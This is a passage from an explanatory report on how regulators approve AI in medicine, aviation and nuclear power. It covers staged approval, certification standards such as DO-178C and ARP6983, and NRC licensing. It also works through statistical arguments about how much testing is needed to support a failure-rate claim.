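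Even for a narrow use, deciding which errors are acceptable is difficult. TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. If this meant that each statement in a note had a 1.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about one in five notes with 20 statements would contain an error. Some members of the Airlock's expert committee wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee this in their own notes. Severity also matters, because a wrong appointment time is less serious than an invented allergy.

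### Faster or stricter approval

Delaying a good product can harm patients. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it. At that rate, a programme that screens 500,000 women a year would find about 700 more cancers, although some of them might never have caused harm. The trial took almost five years from its first participant to its final results, and by then a newer version of the AI existed. Slow approval of updates can also do harm, since the MHRA notes that a system may become less safe if its maker cannot correct it when conditions change.

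Abulibdeh and colleagues argue for stricter requirements. Makers of new drugs have to show in clinical trials that their products work, but most makers of AI devices only have to show similarity to an earlier product. Clearance can bring investment and insurance payments whether or not patients benefit, so companies have little reason to pay for a trial afterwards. Other countries often rely on American clearance, so the effects of weak evidence can spread. In a British consultation, 73% of 761 respondents disagreed that current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent clinicians or patients in general.

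Staged approval is probably the better option for many products. Lee and colleagues suggest temporary clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a similar proposal that a British commission made in September 2026. New AI models would start with the equivalent of a learner driver's "L-plates", under close supervision and tight restrictions, and receive fuller authorisation after performing well in practice. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, public access to safety information and stronger enforcement powers.

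For the X-ray program, the first stage could involve ten hospitals that each see 30 patients with a collapsed lung every month. Radiologists would still read every image, so they could find most of the program's misses. After ten months, the hospitals would have about 3,000 cases. If the program had missed none of them, that would be enough to support a miss rate below one in 1,000. The maker would get early access to the market, and the regulator would get evidence from ordinary patients instead of a selected test set.

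This works best for common conditions whose correct diagnosis soon becomes clear. For breast screening, the hospitals would have to wait about two years for the interval cancers to appear. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, also questions whether the NHS has the staff, skills and systems to do the monitoring. A temporary clearance is also a weak safeguard unless the regulator is willing to let it expire, even after hospitals have reorganised their work around the product.

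## Certifying AI in aviation

Before an airline can install the diversion program in its cockpits, a regulator has to approve the equipment that runs it. The regulations are short. They require that a system perform its intended function and that its dangerous failures be rare enough, and they let the maker propose a means of compliance, which is a way to show that the system meets these requirements. For software, makers usually choose DO-178C, an industry standard that both the FAA and EASA accept. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, expects the regulations to work for trained networks but finds the existing software guidance inadequate.

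### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers begin with a safety assessment. They work out the worst that could happen if each function failed or misled the crew, and this determines its design assurance level (DAL). For large aircraft, the scale looks like this:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
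| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | May be above 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

No formula connects the last two columns. The rate applies to the failure whatever its cause, and DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software. Regulators instead accept that software developed with enough care is fit for a function that must fail no more often than the rate allows.

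Suppose the diversion program must never recommend a runway that is too short. For a conventional program, engineers turn this into a software requirement to compare the runway's length with the landing distance the aircraft needs. They then write more detailed requirements, such as correcting for a wet surface, and a programmer writes code for each. Reviewers check that every requirement is implemented in code and that all the code can be traced to a requirement.

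Testers derive their tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code run, a check called structural coverage. If the wet-runway correction never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is surplus. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at levels B and A they must also exercise every decision. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. At level D, developers test against the main requirements but do not have to trace individual lines or measure coverage.

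### Which objectives a network cannot meet

If a neural network replaces this code, reviewers can still confirm that the computer multiplies and adds the stored weights correctly. But, as the FAA explains, the learned algorithm replaces the detailed requirements, and engineers can't derive it from the higher-level requirements or show that it covers them.

Structural coverage is too easy to achieve for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The developer meets the coverage objective without learning whether a requirement or a type of training example is missing.

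*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) partly blames unpredictability, because traceability assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Unpredictability is a problem for language models, but not for the networks that avionics companies want to certify first. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace says that his company freezes its models after training, which makes them repeatable. Repeatability makes a failure easier to reproduce, but it does not explain why a weight has a particular value.

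The mismatch is smallest at the lower levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work that fitted networks, including one that recognises runway signs, into the conventional process up to level C. At level D, the most troublesome objectives don't apply.

### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA also sorts AI by the role it leaves to people:

| EASA level | Role of the person | The diversion program at this level |
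|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no direct contact with the AI, which plays no part in decisions | Sorts weather records in the background |
| 1 | Gets help from the AI with information or decisions | Suggests airports to the pilot |
| 2 | Oversees decisions or actions that the AI takes automatically | Changes the route while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Intervenes little or not at all during the operation | Diverts an uncrewed cargo aircraft |

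This scale is separate from the design assurance levels. A program that only makes suggestions is at EASA's Level 1, but it could still need DAL C if a bad suggestion would seriously reduce safety margins.

EASA can make its guidance on AI binding for a particular project. After companies proposed to put neural networks in aircraft, the agency issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). Applicants subject to it must meet every relevant objective in the guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that developers train on labelled examples before installation, and none at DAL A or B. Developers also cannot claim a lower level simply because the network is a small part of a larger system.

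EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. The maker of the diversion program would have to show that it works throughout its declared operating envelope, control how the developers select and label the data, and give pilots enough information to understand the program's limits. The maker would also have to define a workable role for the pilot, including how to override the program and recover from its mistakes. EASA says that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, which is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

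The proposal would not change much by itself. A second proposal is supposed to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would appear in 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal.

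The technical guidance has moved further ahead of the rules. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems. EASA says that with Level 3 systems, the person may be at a remote location or not present at all. In early December, EASA still listed the document as a proposal.

### The FAA's project-by-project approach

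The FAA starts with individual products instead of a general framework. It agrees with each applicant on the evidence in a document called an issue paper, begins with low-risk functions, and plans to turn the lessons into general guidance. Its roadmap leaves out most ethical questions. If a system that monitors pilots' health worked less well for some ethnic groups, the FAA would treat that as a safety problem.

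The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. If the diversion program's maker retrains it once a year on recent flights, each version is learned AI, and the maker must assure it before release. If each aircraft's copy instead adjusted its weights after every flight, an airline with 200 aircraft could soon have 200 different versions. Nobody could approve each one, so the maker would have to show that the learning process can never make the program unsafe. The FAA thinks learning AI may require new regulations, and in 2024 it expected research on the subject to stay at an early stage for more than three years.

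The FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for learned AI in highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It planned draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for formal advisory circulars.

One line of research uses the three checks described earlier (intent, correctness and innocuity), which the FAA calls "Overarching Properties". In a study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied them to an AI system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. Developers using this approach can argue for each property directly instead of following DO-178C's list of objectives. However, the FAA considers innocuity the hardest property to show for AI, and arguing for it directly still requires evidence that developers lack.

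The agency has also begun to use AI itself. The FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) describes software that searches safety reports and flight data from more than 200 operators for signs of danger, and leaves the safety decisions to experts. An AI air traffic tool called SMART has been more controversial. In October 2026, Democratic members of Congress sought a review of how the FAA had assessed the tool's risks, according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026). In November, House Democrats asked about testing, staff training and oversight, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so no separate applicant has to convince it that such a tool is safe.

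### A joint standard, still in draft

DO-178C works internationally because one committee wrote it and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept it. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (working group WG-114) and SAE International (committee G-34) has been trying to produce an equivalent for machine learning. It would be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

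The draft adds a layer between the system and its software. This layer, the "machine learning constituent", contains one or more trained models and the data processing they need. Developers write requirements for the constituent, manage its data, and train and verify the model using the W-shaped process described earlier. They then apply DO-178C to the software that runs the model. The traceability problem remains, but reviewers no longer have to treat a weight as a design decision. They trace the code to the trained model and assess the model through its data and measured performance.

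The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that are fixed after training on labelled examples. Developers must still do the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment gives a development assurance level (DAL) above C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

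The testing time required supports this limit. Showing that a system meets Level C's failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 hours of realistic testing without a failure, or four months on 100 simulators. Showing that it meets Level B's rate of 10⁻⁷ would take 34 years on the same simulators.

The limit also depends on a correct hazard assessment. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS, for example, corresponds to level C. If a function's hazard is rated too low, the network that performs it could meet every objective in the new standard and still be far too dangerous.

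Publication of the standard has been delayed repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the target moved to June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and it lists a study of what reinforcement learning would require for June 2027. Even when it is published, the first edition will go no higher than level C, so the FAA's hope of having methods for highly critical functions by 2027 looks optimistic.

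Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. Among other things, the FAA wants requirements for the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, the model's sensitivity to small input changes, and how well the data cover the valid inputs. This seems the right priority, since a good process alone is weak evidence of a low failure rate. The committee describes its own approach as performance-based too, so the disagreement may be mostly about emphasis.

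### The cruise-altitude network

The clearest success so far, though modest, is the FAA's approval of an issue paper that sets out how to show that a small neural network complies with the regulations. Collins Aerospace built the network to recommend a cruising altitude to pilots. Ford says that the approval took over a year of work with the agency. The approved method applies to several categories of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Cofer of Collins, do not report any flights with the network.

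Collins gave the FAA three kinds of evidence:

- a description of the network and its operating envelope
- an account of the training data and process
- test results for accuracy and reliability

The function is at DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins chose it to try out the approval process, not to add a new capability.

The choice made the evidence much easier to obtain. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, and developers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any flight they can simulate. If they compared the network with the algorithm on 3 million realistic flights and found no unacceptable difference, they could claim a failure rate below one in a million flights. The method would work much less well for a network that recognises aircraft in camera images, because there is no such algorithm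 to compare it with.

PilotEye, from Daedalean and Avidyne, is a network of that harder kind. It uses cameras to help pilots notice other aircraft. Daedalean says the FAA and EASA both issued project documents for its technology in April 2022. Avionics News (2023) describes the company's system as DAL C. *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick, 2024) reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) expected the first formal approvals under EASA's approach by the end of that year.

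The FAA's roadmap also counts ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, as a use of machine learning. The developers of ACAS X used a computer to optimise the advice in its lookup tables, based on a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft, and conventional software reads the tables. This avoids much of the problem with DO-178C, but is practical only when a table can list all the relevant situations.

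### AI tools that help to build aircraft

An AI used to develop aircraft software can introduce faults even if the AI itself never runs on the aircraft. DO-178C distinguishes development tools, such as code generators, which can introduce errors, from verification tools, which can fail to detect them. Makers may have to "qualify" a tool by showing that it is dependable enough for its job. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, explains that the rigour required depends on what the tool could affect and on the level of the aircraft software.

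EASA says that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without this check, the maker should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This extends a principle in DO-178C, which requires qualification only when a tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies the result. A language model could therefore write part of the diversion program's code, provided that engineers review and test it as strictly as they would a colleague's.

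Tan tried a similar arrangement on the structural analysis of part of a wing. An AI wrote a program that generates the part's geometry, and the result had to pass automatic checks before engineers could use it. It passed all 23 on the first attempt. Later in the analysis, some calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough did not meet the standard set in advance, so the procedure sent those results to an engineer instead of passing them.

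The word "fully" makes EASA's condition hard to meet. If a language model proposes 200 test cases, engineers can confirm that each one is correct without discovering that another is missing. To verify that the list is complete, they would have to redo most of the work. The check also has to be independent in practice, but a second language model may overlook the same case.

Daleo (2026) reports in *Bedford* that the FAA is considering using AI in certification projects. The roadmap suggests that one model might eventually read all the documents about an aircraft, which no person can do, and look for gaps. Staff can easily check a gap that the model reports but not one that it misses, so the model would be safer as an addition to human reviewers than as a replacement for them.

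Training software is a development tool that can introduce errors, so EASA expects developers to qualify it if they rely on the training process as evidence. EASA prefers developers to rely on that process as little as possible and concentrate on verifying the frozen model, but nobody can fully verify a vision network's output.

### Cost, delay and the safety bar

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that separate American and European approvals could make machine learning too expensive to use. They give no cost figures, and their employers would benefit from a simpler system, but the complaint is reasonable where both regulators want the same evidence in different formats. They suggest joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which each regulator accepts some of the other's findings. Neither proposal would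 require weaker evidence. However, a second review has some value because one regulator may notice what the other missed.

Others object that certification is too slow. Speaking to the panel that Evans describes, Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, said certification cannot keep up with technology unless regulators accept more evidence from simulation. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US transportation secretary called for faster aircraft certification in general, citing long timelines and foreign competition.

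Damush also said that engineers had flown over 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a system that detects other traffic. If they had used all of those encounters for testing instead, and the system had never missed an aircraft, the result would support a miss rate of no more than about one in 5,700 encounters. Simulation could provide far more usable encounters if the simulated images contain whatever makes real aircraft hard to see.

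Updates are a stronger reason to change certification, because the cost of assuring each new version can discourage improvements. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, would like a way to update trained models periodically without full recertification. The change control plans for medical AI could serve as an example.

The case for keeping the current standard is strongest at levels A and B, where no available method can show that a neural network fails rarely enough. At levels C and D, delaying certification may do safety more harm than good. For example, a camera system that detects traffic the pilot has missed could prevent a collision, although its maker should have to measure whether pilots look out of the window less when they use it.

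Starting with low-risk functions will help with the higher levels only if the industry collects the right data. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with the cruise-altitude network. If there were no failures, those 3 million hours would be enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million hours. But pilots may not notice when a recommended altitude is slightly wrong. Airlines would therefore have to record each recommendation and its inputs so that someone could check it against the original algorithm's answer. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that a camera system can find a runway in fog.

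## Licensing AI in nuclear power

A nuclear regulator licenses a whole plant and the organisation that runs it. The operator who wants the fault-diagnosis program therefore has to show that the plant would stay safe with it in the control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies this approach to AI in general, evaluating how AI tools would affect activities that already need its permission rather than regulating AI as a separate technology.

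### How a reactor's safety systems are licensed

Nuclear safety relies on several independent layers of protection, known as defence in depth. Careful design and maintenance prevent most faults, and control systems correct small deviations. If these fail, a protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. A containment building holds back radioactive material if the fuel is damaged, and emergency plans protect people nearby if any escapes.

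Engineers classify each function by its importance to safety. International standards use category A for the most important functions, such as shutting down the reactor, and categories B and C for less important ones. Software for category A functions must meet the strictest standard, IEC 60880. American rules mainly distinguish equipment that is "safety-related" from equipment that is not.

Under the single-failure criterion, a central American requirement, a safety system must still work if any one of its components fails. Plants therefore measure important quantities through several separate channels, and the protection system might shut the reactor down when any two of four channels detect a problem. This works well against a broken sensor but does not help if all four channels run the same faulty program, so designers often add a backup of a different kind. Britain's Sizewell B, for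 example, has a computer-based protection system and a second one that uses hardwired circuits. Four copies of one neural network would have the same weakness as four copies of a faulty program, because they would all misread the same plant fault.

American regulation relies on detailed rules and on regulatory guides that describe acceptable ways to meet them. British law instead sets the goal of reducing risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator argues in a safety case that the plant meets this goal, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges the argument against its published principles. An American applicant may find that the rules were written for a technician doing the task it wants to give to AI. A British operator is less likely to face this problem but has to build more of the safety argument itself.

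### From document searches to reactor control

The Canadian, British and American regulators set out a common approach in CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). (CNSC is the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission.) They sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. Applied to some likely uses, the scheme gives roughly this:

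| Use of AI | Importance of a failure | Independence | What the operator would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching plant documents | Low | Low | Staff check the original document before acting |
| Forecasting maintenance | Usually low | Low | Skipping some maintenance does not cause more shutdowns |
| Diagnosing a fault for staff | High | Depends on the time available | Staff can detect a wrong diagnosis in time |
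| Adjusting the plant's controls | Low to high | High | Other systems keep the plant safe whatever the AI does |
| Triggering an emergency shutdown | High | High | The AI meets the reliability target for the function |

Whether the fault-diagnosis program only advises staff depends on how much time they have. If they need ten minutes to check a diagnosis and have an hour to act, they can treat it as advice. If they have only five minutes, they must either ignore the diagnosis or trust it unchecked, in which case the program in effect makes the decision. The operator could avoid this by using the program only for faults that develop slowly and leaving fast ones to automatic protection.

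Even a maintenance forecast can affect safety. The three regulators give the example of an AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often and forces the reactor to shut down. If a plant has one such shutdown a year and its protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, the system will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. If the new maintenance schedule causes three shutdowns a year, the system will fail about once in 3,300 years, although nobody has changed it.

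Nuclear plants have started by using AI for work outside the safety classes. In 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI program for searching technical documents, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The program is outside the safety classes because it has no part in controlling the reactor.

Machine learning also has a longer history in online monitoring, where software predicts what a sensor should read from the readings of related sensors. A growing difference between the predicted and actual readings suggests that the sensor has drifted and needs recalibrating. A mistake could leave a drifting safety sensor in service, even though the software doesn't itself trigger a shutdown. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) says that the NRC's earlier evaluations of machine learning can inform its requirements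 for modern uses.

Adelard reports that many proposals for using AI concern design and maintenance rather than operation, because staff in those areas have a better chance of verifying the output. It also expects plants to buy more equipment containing code written by language models. AI could therefore affect a safety system even if its operator never decided to use AI, unless the operator asks suppliers how they wrote the software.

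### What the three regulators agree on

The three regulators mainly advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, and putting simple protection around AI where it is needed. For the control-room program, they would expect the operator to find the existing standards on control rooms, software and safety classification, identify where AI does not fit them, and deal with the remaining risks.

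They also accept that AI can reduce risk. In one example, an AI handles material in a glove box (a sealed cabinet for radioactive substances) so that workers receive less radiation. A small chance that the AI damages the cabinet may be acceptable, but the designers should plan how to recover if it does.

Approval of an AI system for one use does not carry over to another. A camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building may work less well in a room full of safety equipment, where the lighting and background differ. Approval in one country also does not carry over to another, because each regulator may want its own assessment.

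According to the paper, no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. However, a long run of tests without failures does put a statistical bound on the failure rate if the network is frozen and the mix of cases is known. But nobody knows the mix of cases in a reactor accident, so the regulators are right in practice for the uses that matter most.

The principles are not requirements or formal guidance, and the regulators did not expect AI standards specific to nuclear power in the near future. Britain has gone further by trying out example cases for AI systems. Adelard reports that ONR and a nuclear industry research forum funded a regulatory sandbox in 2023, in which Adelard helped to write example safety, security and environmental cases. The exercise identified the aspects that were hardest to justify, but the example cases do not license any system. Adelard's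 more recent work for ONR assumes, as the draft aviation standard does, that networks stop learning before they enter service.

In 2022, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a survey of the opportunities and challenges of AI. Its ISOP network, which promotes innovation at operating plants, has a working group on AI.

### What the American gap assessment found

The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to find out whether NRC rules could accommodate AI. The assessment, published in October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the assessment found potential gaps in 71 guides.

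Most of the gaps arise because the guides assume that people do the work. The largest group of gaps concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. Other guides describe how to keep control-room air breathable during an accident. This would matter less if nobody worked there, although the equipment would still need protection. The assessment also includes the questions of whether operators should still train for tasks that an AI normally performs and whether the AI should be able to hand control back to them.

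The regulations themselves are more flexible, since most require an action without saying who must perform it. They also usually leave the method of calculation open, except for emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well steel resists cracking), which must be calculated with models based on physics. An engineer could not simply replace these models with a neural network trained on past results.

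Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, interpret the assessment more broadly, to mean that physics-based models are expected wherever safety is at stake. The two exceptions are narrower than that, though using physics-based models so widely may still be good engineering.

The NRC concludes that its framework is "generally sufficient" for AI. This means that the rules leave room for AI, but it does not establish what evidence would satisfy them. At an event described in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, considered the regulations fairly flexible but thought it harder to verify that an AI is explainable enough to meet them.

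The Southwest Research Institute recommended a pilot project and guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and AI calculations. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to provide guidance. By September 2025 it preferred research reports, interim guidance, staff handbooks or one general guide on AI. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations, relying on industry standards and changing nothing.

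The group wants to begin with specific uses, such as online monitoring. This makes sense for low-risk products, because the agency can learn from real applications before it sets general rules. But Dennis acknowledges that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete. A company planning a more ambitious use may spend years collecting data and then learn that the reviewers wanted something else.

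### Microreactors with few or no operators

A microreactor produces at most about 20 megawatts of electricity, roughly a sixtieth of a large modern reactor's output. In spring 2026 the NRC proposed licensing rules, *Proposed Part 57*, for these and other reactors with similarly low risks. The rules would let companies obtain licences for many identical reactors together, potentially at sites in populated areas. They would also allow remote or autonomous operation, reduce staffing requirements and replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections. According to Power Magazine, one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

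Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the NRC asked for comments by 15 June on remote and autonomous operation. The proposed rule was apparently still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major change finalised under the 2025 presidential order to speed up licensing.

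Another set of rules for advanced reactors, Part 53, is already in force. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry association, says the rules took effect on 29 April and allow for "generally licensed" operators, whom the NRC does not license individually.

A reactor can operate autonomously without AI. A conventional program could keep a simple reactor at steady power and shut it down when a reading leaves its permitted range. AI becomes more attractive if the control system must also adapt to changing demand, diagnose faults and determine whether the reactor should keep running.

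The case for Part 57 is that the reactors it covers will depend little on people or software for safety. Many designs rely on gravity and natural circulation for cooling. The NRC could therefore analyse a single worst-case accident instead of a wide range of events. Its chair, Ho Nieh, said in Exchange Monitor (2026) that such designs have "very simple safety cases". If the worst accident would not expose the public to dangerous radiation, no mistake by an AI controller could do so either, and the controller's failure rate would matter much less.

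This argument holds only if the assumed accident is the worst that the controller could cause. Suppose the analysis assumes the control devices can add power only slowly, but their motors can move them ten times as fast as assumed. An AI that sent the wrong command could then cause a worse accident than the one analysed. The designer could prevent this by using motors that physically cannot exceed the assumed speed, so that the safety case would not depend on the AI.

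On-site staff also deal with problems nobody planned for. They can smell smoke, hear a failing pump or notice that a sensor reading makes no sense. A remote operator sees only what the sensors and the communications link deliver, and an autonomous reactor has to cope without the operator if the link fails. The designer would have to list the tasks that on-site staff do and show who or what will do each one.

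Supervising a fleet adds another difficulty, because several reactors may need attention at the same time. Suppose one person oversees 20 reactors, each of which needs an hour's attention about once a month. If these events are independent, the chance that another reactor will need help within an hour of the first is only about 2.6%. But a faulty software update could cause trouble at all 20 at once. The regulator should therefore ask how many reactors an operator can handle during a shared failure, as well as on an average day.

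The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era* notes that no commercial microreactor is operating anywhere yet, so there are no field records. A fleet would accumulate operating hours quickly but have few emergencies. If 100 reactors each needed an emergency shutdown twice a year, collecting the 30,000 successful shutdowns needed to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take 150 years.

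Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company MSBAI, propose limiting what the AI decides. In their design, learned models suggest actions, a rules engine rejects any that break fixed limits, and a validated physics model makes the final decision. This division is sensible, but several parts of the reactor version are still research targets, and the physics model would need its own evidence.

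### AI in the licensing process

Developers also want to use AI to prepare and review licence applications. NuScale Power spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work to get one reactor design certified. In 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a project to generate parts of licensing documents with AI. The NRC has also studied how it could use AI itself, and found that current tools suited 36 of 61 uses its staff suggested. The NRC says it introduced its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, in 2025.

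Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, go further and propose that AI agents handle much of the exchange between applicant and regulator. It would work roughly like this:

1. The regulator's agent finds a gap in the application and drafts a question.
2. The applicant's agent searches the company's private files and drafts an answer.
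3. The company decides what to disclose, signs it and adds it to a shared record that neither side can alter later.
4. The regulator's agent checks the answer and either closes the question or asks another.
5. People make the decisions that matter for safety.

Dave and colleagues compare the projected cost and duration of a review with a baseline that they reconstructed from past cases:

| Method | Cost | Time |
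|---|---|---|
| Present process | $89 million | 42 months |
| Each side uses its own AI agents | $54–74 million | 21 months |
| The agents communicate through the shared system | $21–44 million | 15 months |

Most of the time saved would come from using agents at all, and much of the cost saving from the shared system. These savings are projections. The researchers analysed 1,236 NRC documents and built a working pilot, but they have not taken a real application through the process. Some delays would also remain even if agents exchanged documents faster. For example, NuScale redesigned valves in its emergency cooling system during the review, and engineers would still have had to design and test the new valves.

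In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to plans to generate licensing documents with language models. They argue that engineers work out why a plant is safe during licensing, and that the documents only record this work. A company that generates the documents may therefore not understand why its plant is safe. A language model can also make plausible mistakes that are hard to find in a long technical text. Guerra and Khlaaf see these tools as part of a wider effort to weaken nuclear regulation so that AI companies can get electricity sooner.

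Dave and colleagues answer that people would keep control of important decisions and that the shared record would make every step traceable. The record would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but a signed, unaltered answer can still be wrong. People may also lose their understanding of a design if they see only the agents' final questions and answers, the same danger that Bloomfield sees in generated safety cases.

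Much licensing work requires little judgement. Software could check cross-references, find earlier decisions or flag where two chapters give different values for the same pressure, and engineers would have more time for the difficult questions. The Nuclear Institute's *AI4Nuclear*, a set of proposals for a British strategy, calls for guidance on using generative AI in technical documents and safety cases. That guidance could distinguish routine tasks from those that need an engineer's judgement.

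Researchers could test the stronger claims about AI reviewers by giving an AI the first version of an application whose review has finished, then counting how many of the questions that led to design changes appear in its output. The application would need to be one that was not in the AI's training data. An AI that finds most of the formatting errors but misses a design problem, such as one with a valve, would save time without replacing the review.

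### Training and testing on simulated accidents

Although hospitals can collect thousands of X-rays that show disease, reactor accidents are so rare, and reactors differ so much, that the fault-diagnosis program would have to learn almost entirely from simulations. Its developers could generate 30,000 simulations, but the results would apply to the real plant only if the simulator behaved like it.

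Engineers can check a simulator against records of normal operation and minor faults. For serious accidents, they rely on experiments in smaller test facilities or on single components, and use physics to extend the results to a full-sized plant. The simulator's predictions are therefore least certain for serious accidents, when the operator most wants the program's help.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, yet the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. Operators concluded that the system held too much water and reduced the emergency cooling. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the simulator used to train the operators could not reproduce a rising level together with falling pressure. A neural network trained on that simulator would have had no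 examples of this combination either, and testing it on the same simulator would not have revealed the gap.

Real accidents can also damage instruments. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, flooding cut the power to most of the instruments in some control rooms. A program trained on complete, accurate readings might give a confident diagnosis from a few false ones, so its developers would have to simulate failed sensors as well as failed pumps.

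Suppose the program diagnoses 30,000 simulated faults without error, enough to support a failure rate below one in 10,000 on the simulator. If differences between the plant and the simulator cause a wrong diagnosis in one real fault in 100, the program's true failure rate would be about 1%, or 100 times the claimed limit. To show that such differences cause a wrong diagnosis in fewer than one fault in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 real faults, all diagnosed correctly, which is more than any plant has.

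Developers can reduce the problem by training the program on one simulator and testing it on another, written by a different team. They should also test it on recordings of real faults that they did not use to adjust either simulator. A large disagreement between the results would expose a weakness, but agreement would be weaker evidence, since both teams may have used the same experiments and made the same simplifications. AI4Nuclear proposes shared test facilities with synthetic data, digital twins (simulations kept in step with a real plant) and replays of safety-critical scenarios. These would make tests easier to repeat and compare, but someone would still have to show how far each simulation can be trusted.

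The operator could also limit the program to ordinary faults, for which real records exist, and have it withdraw its advice when the readings move outside the range that engineers have checked against real data. The program would then offer no help in a severe accident, when staff would follow their existing procedures, but the safety case would not depend on simulations that nobody can verify.
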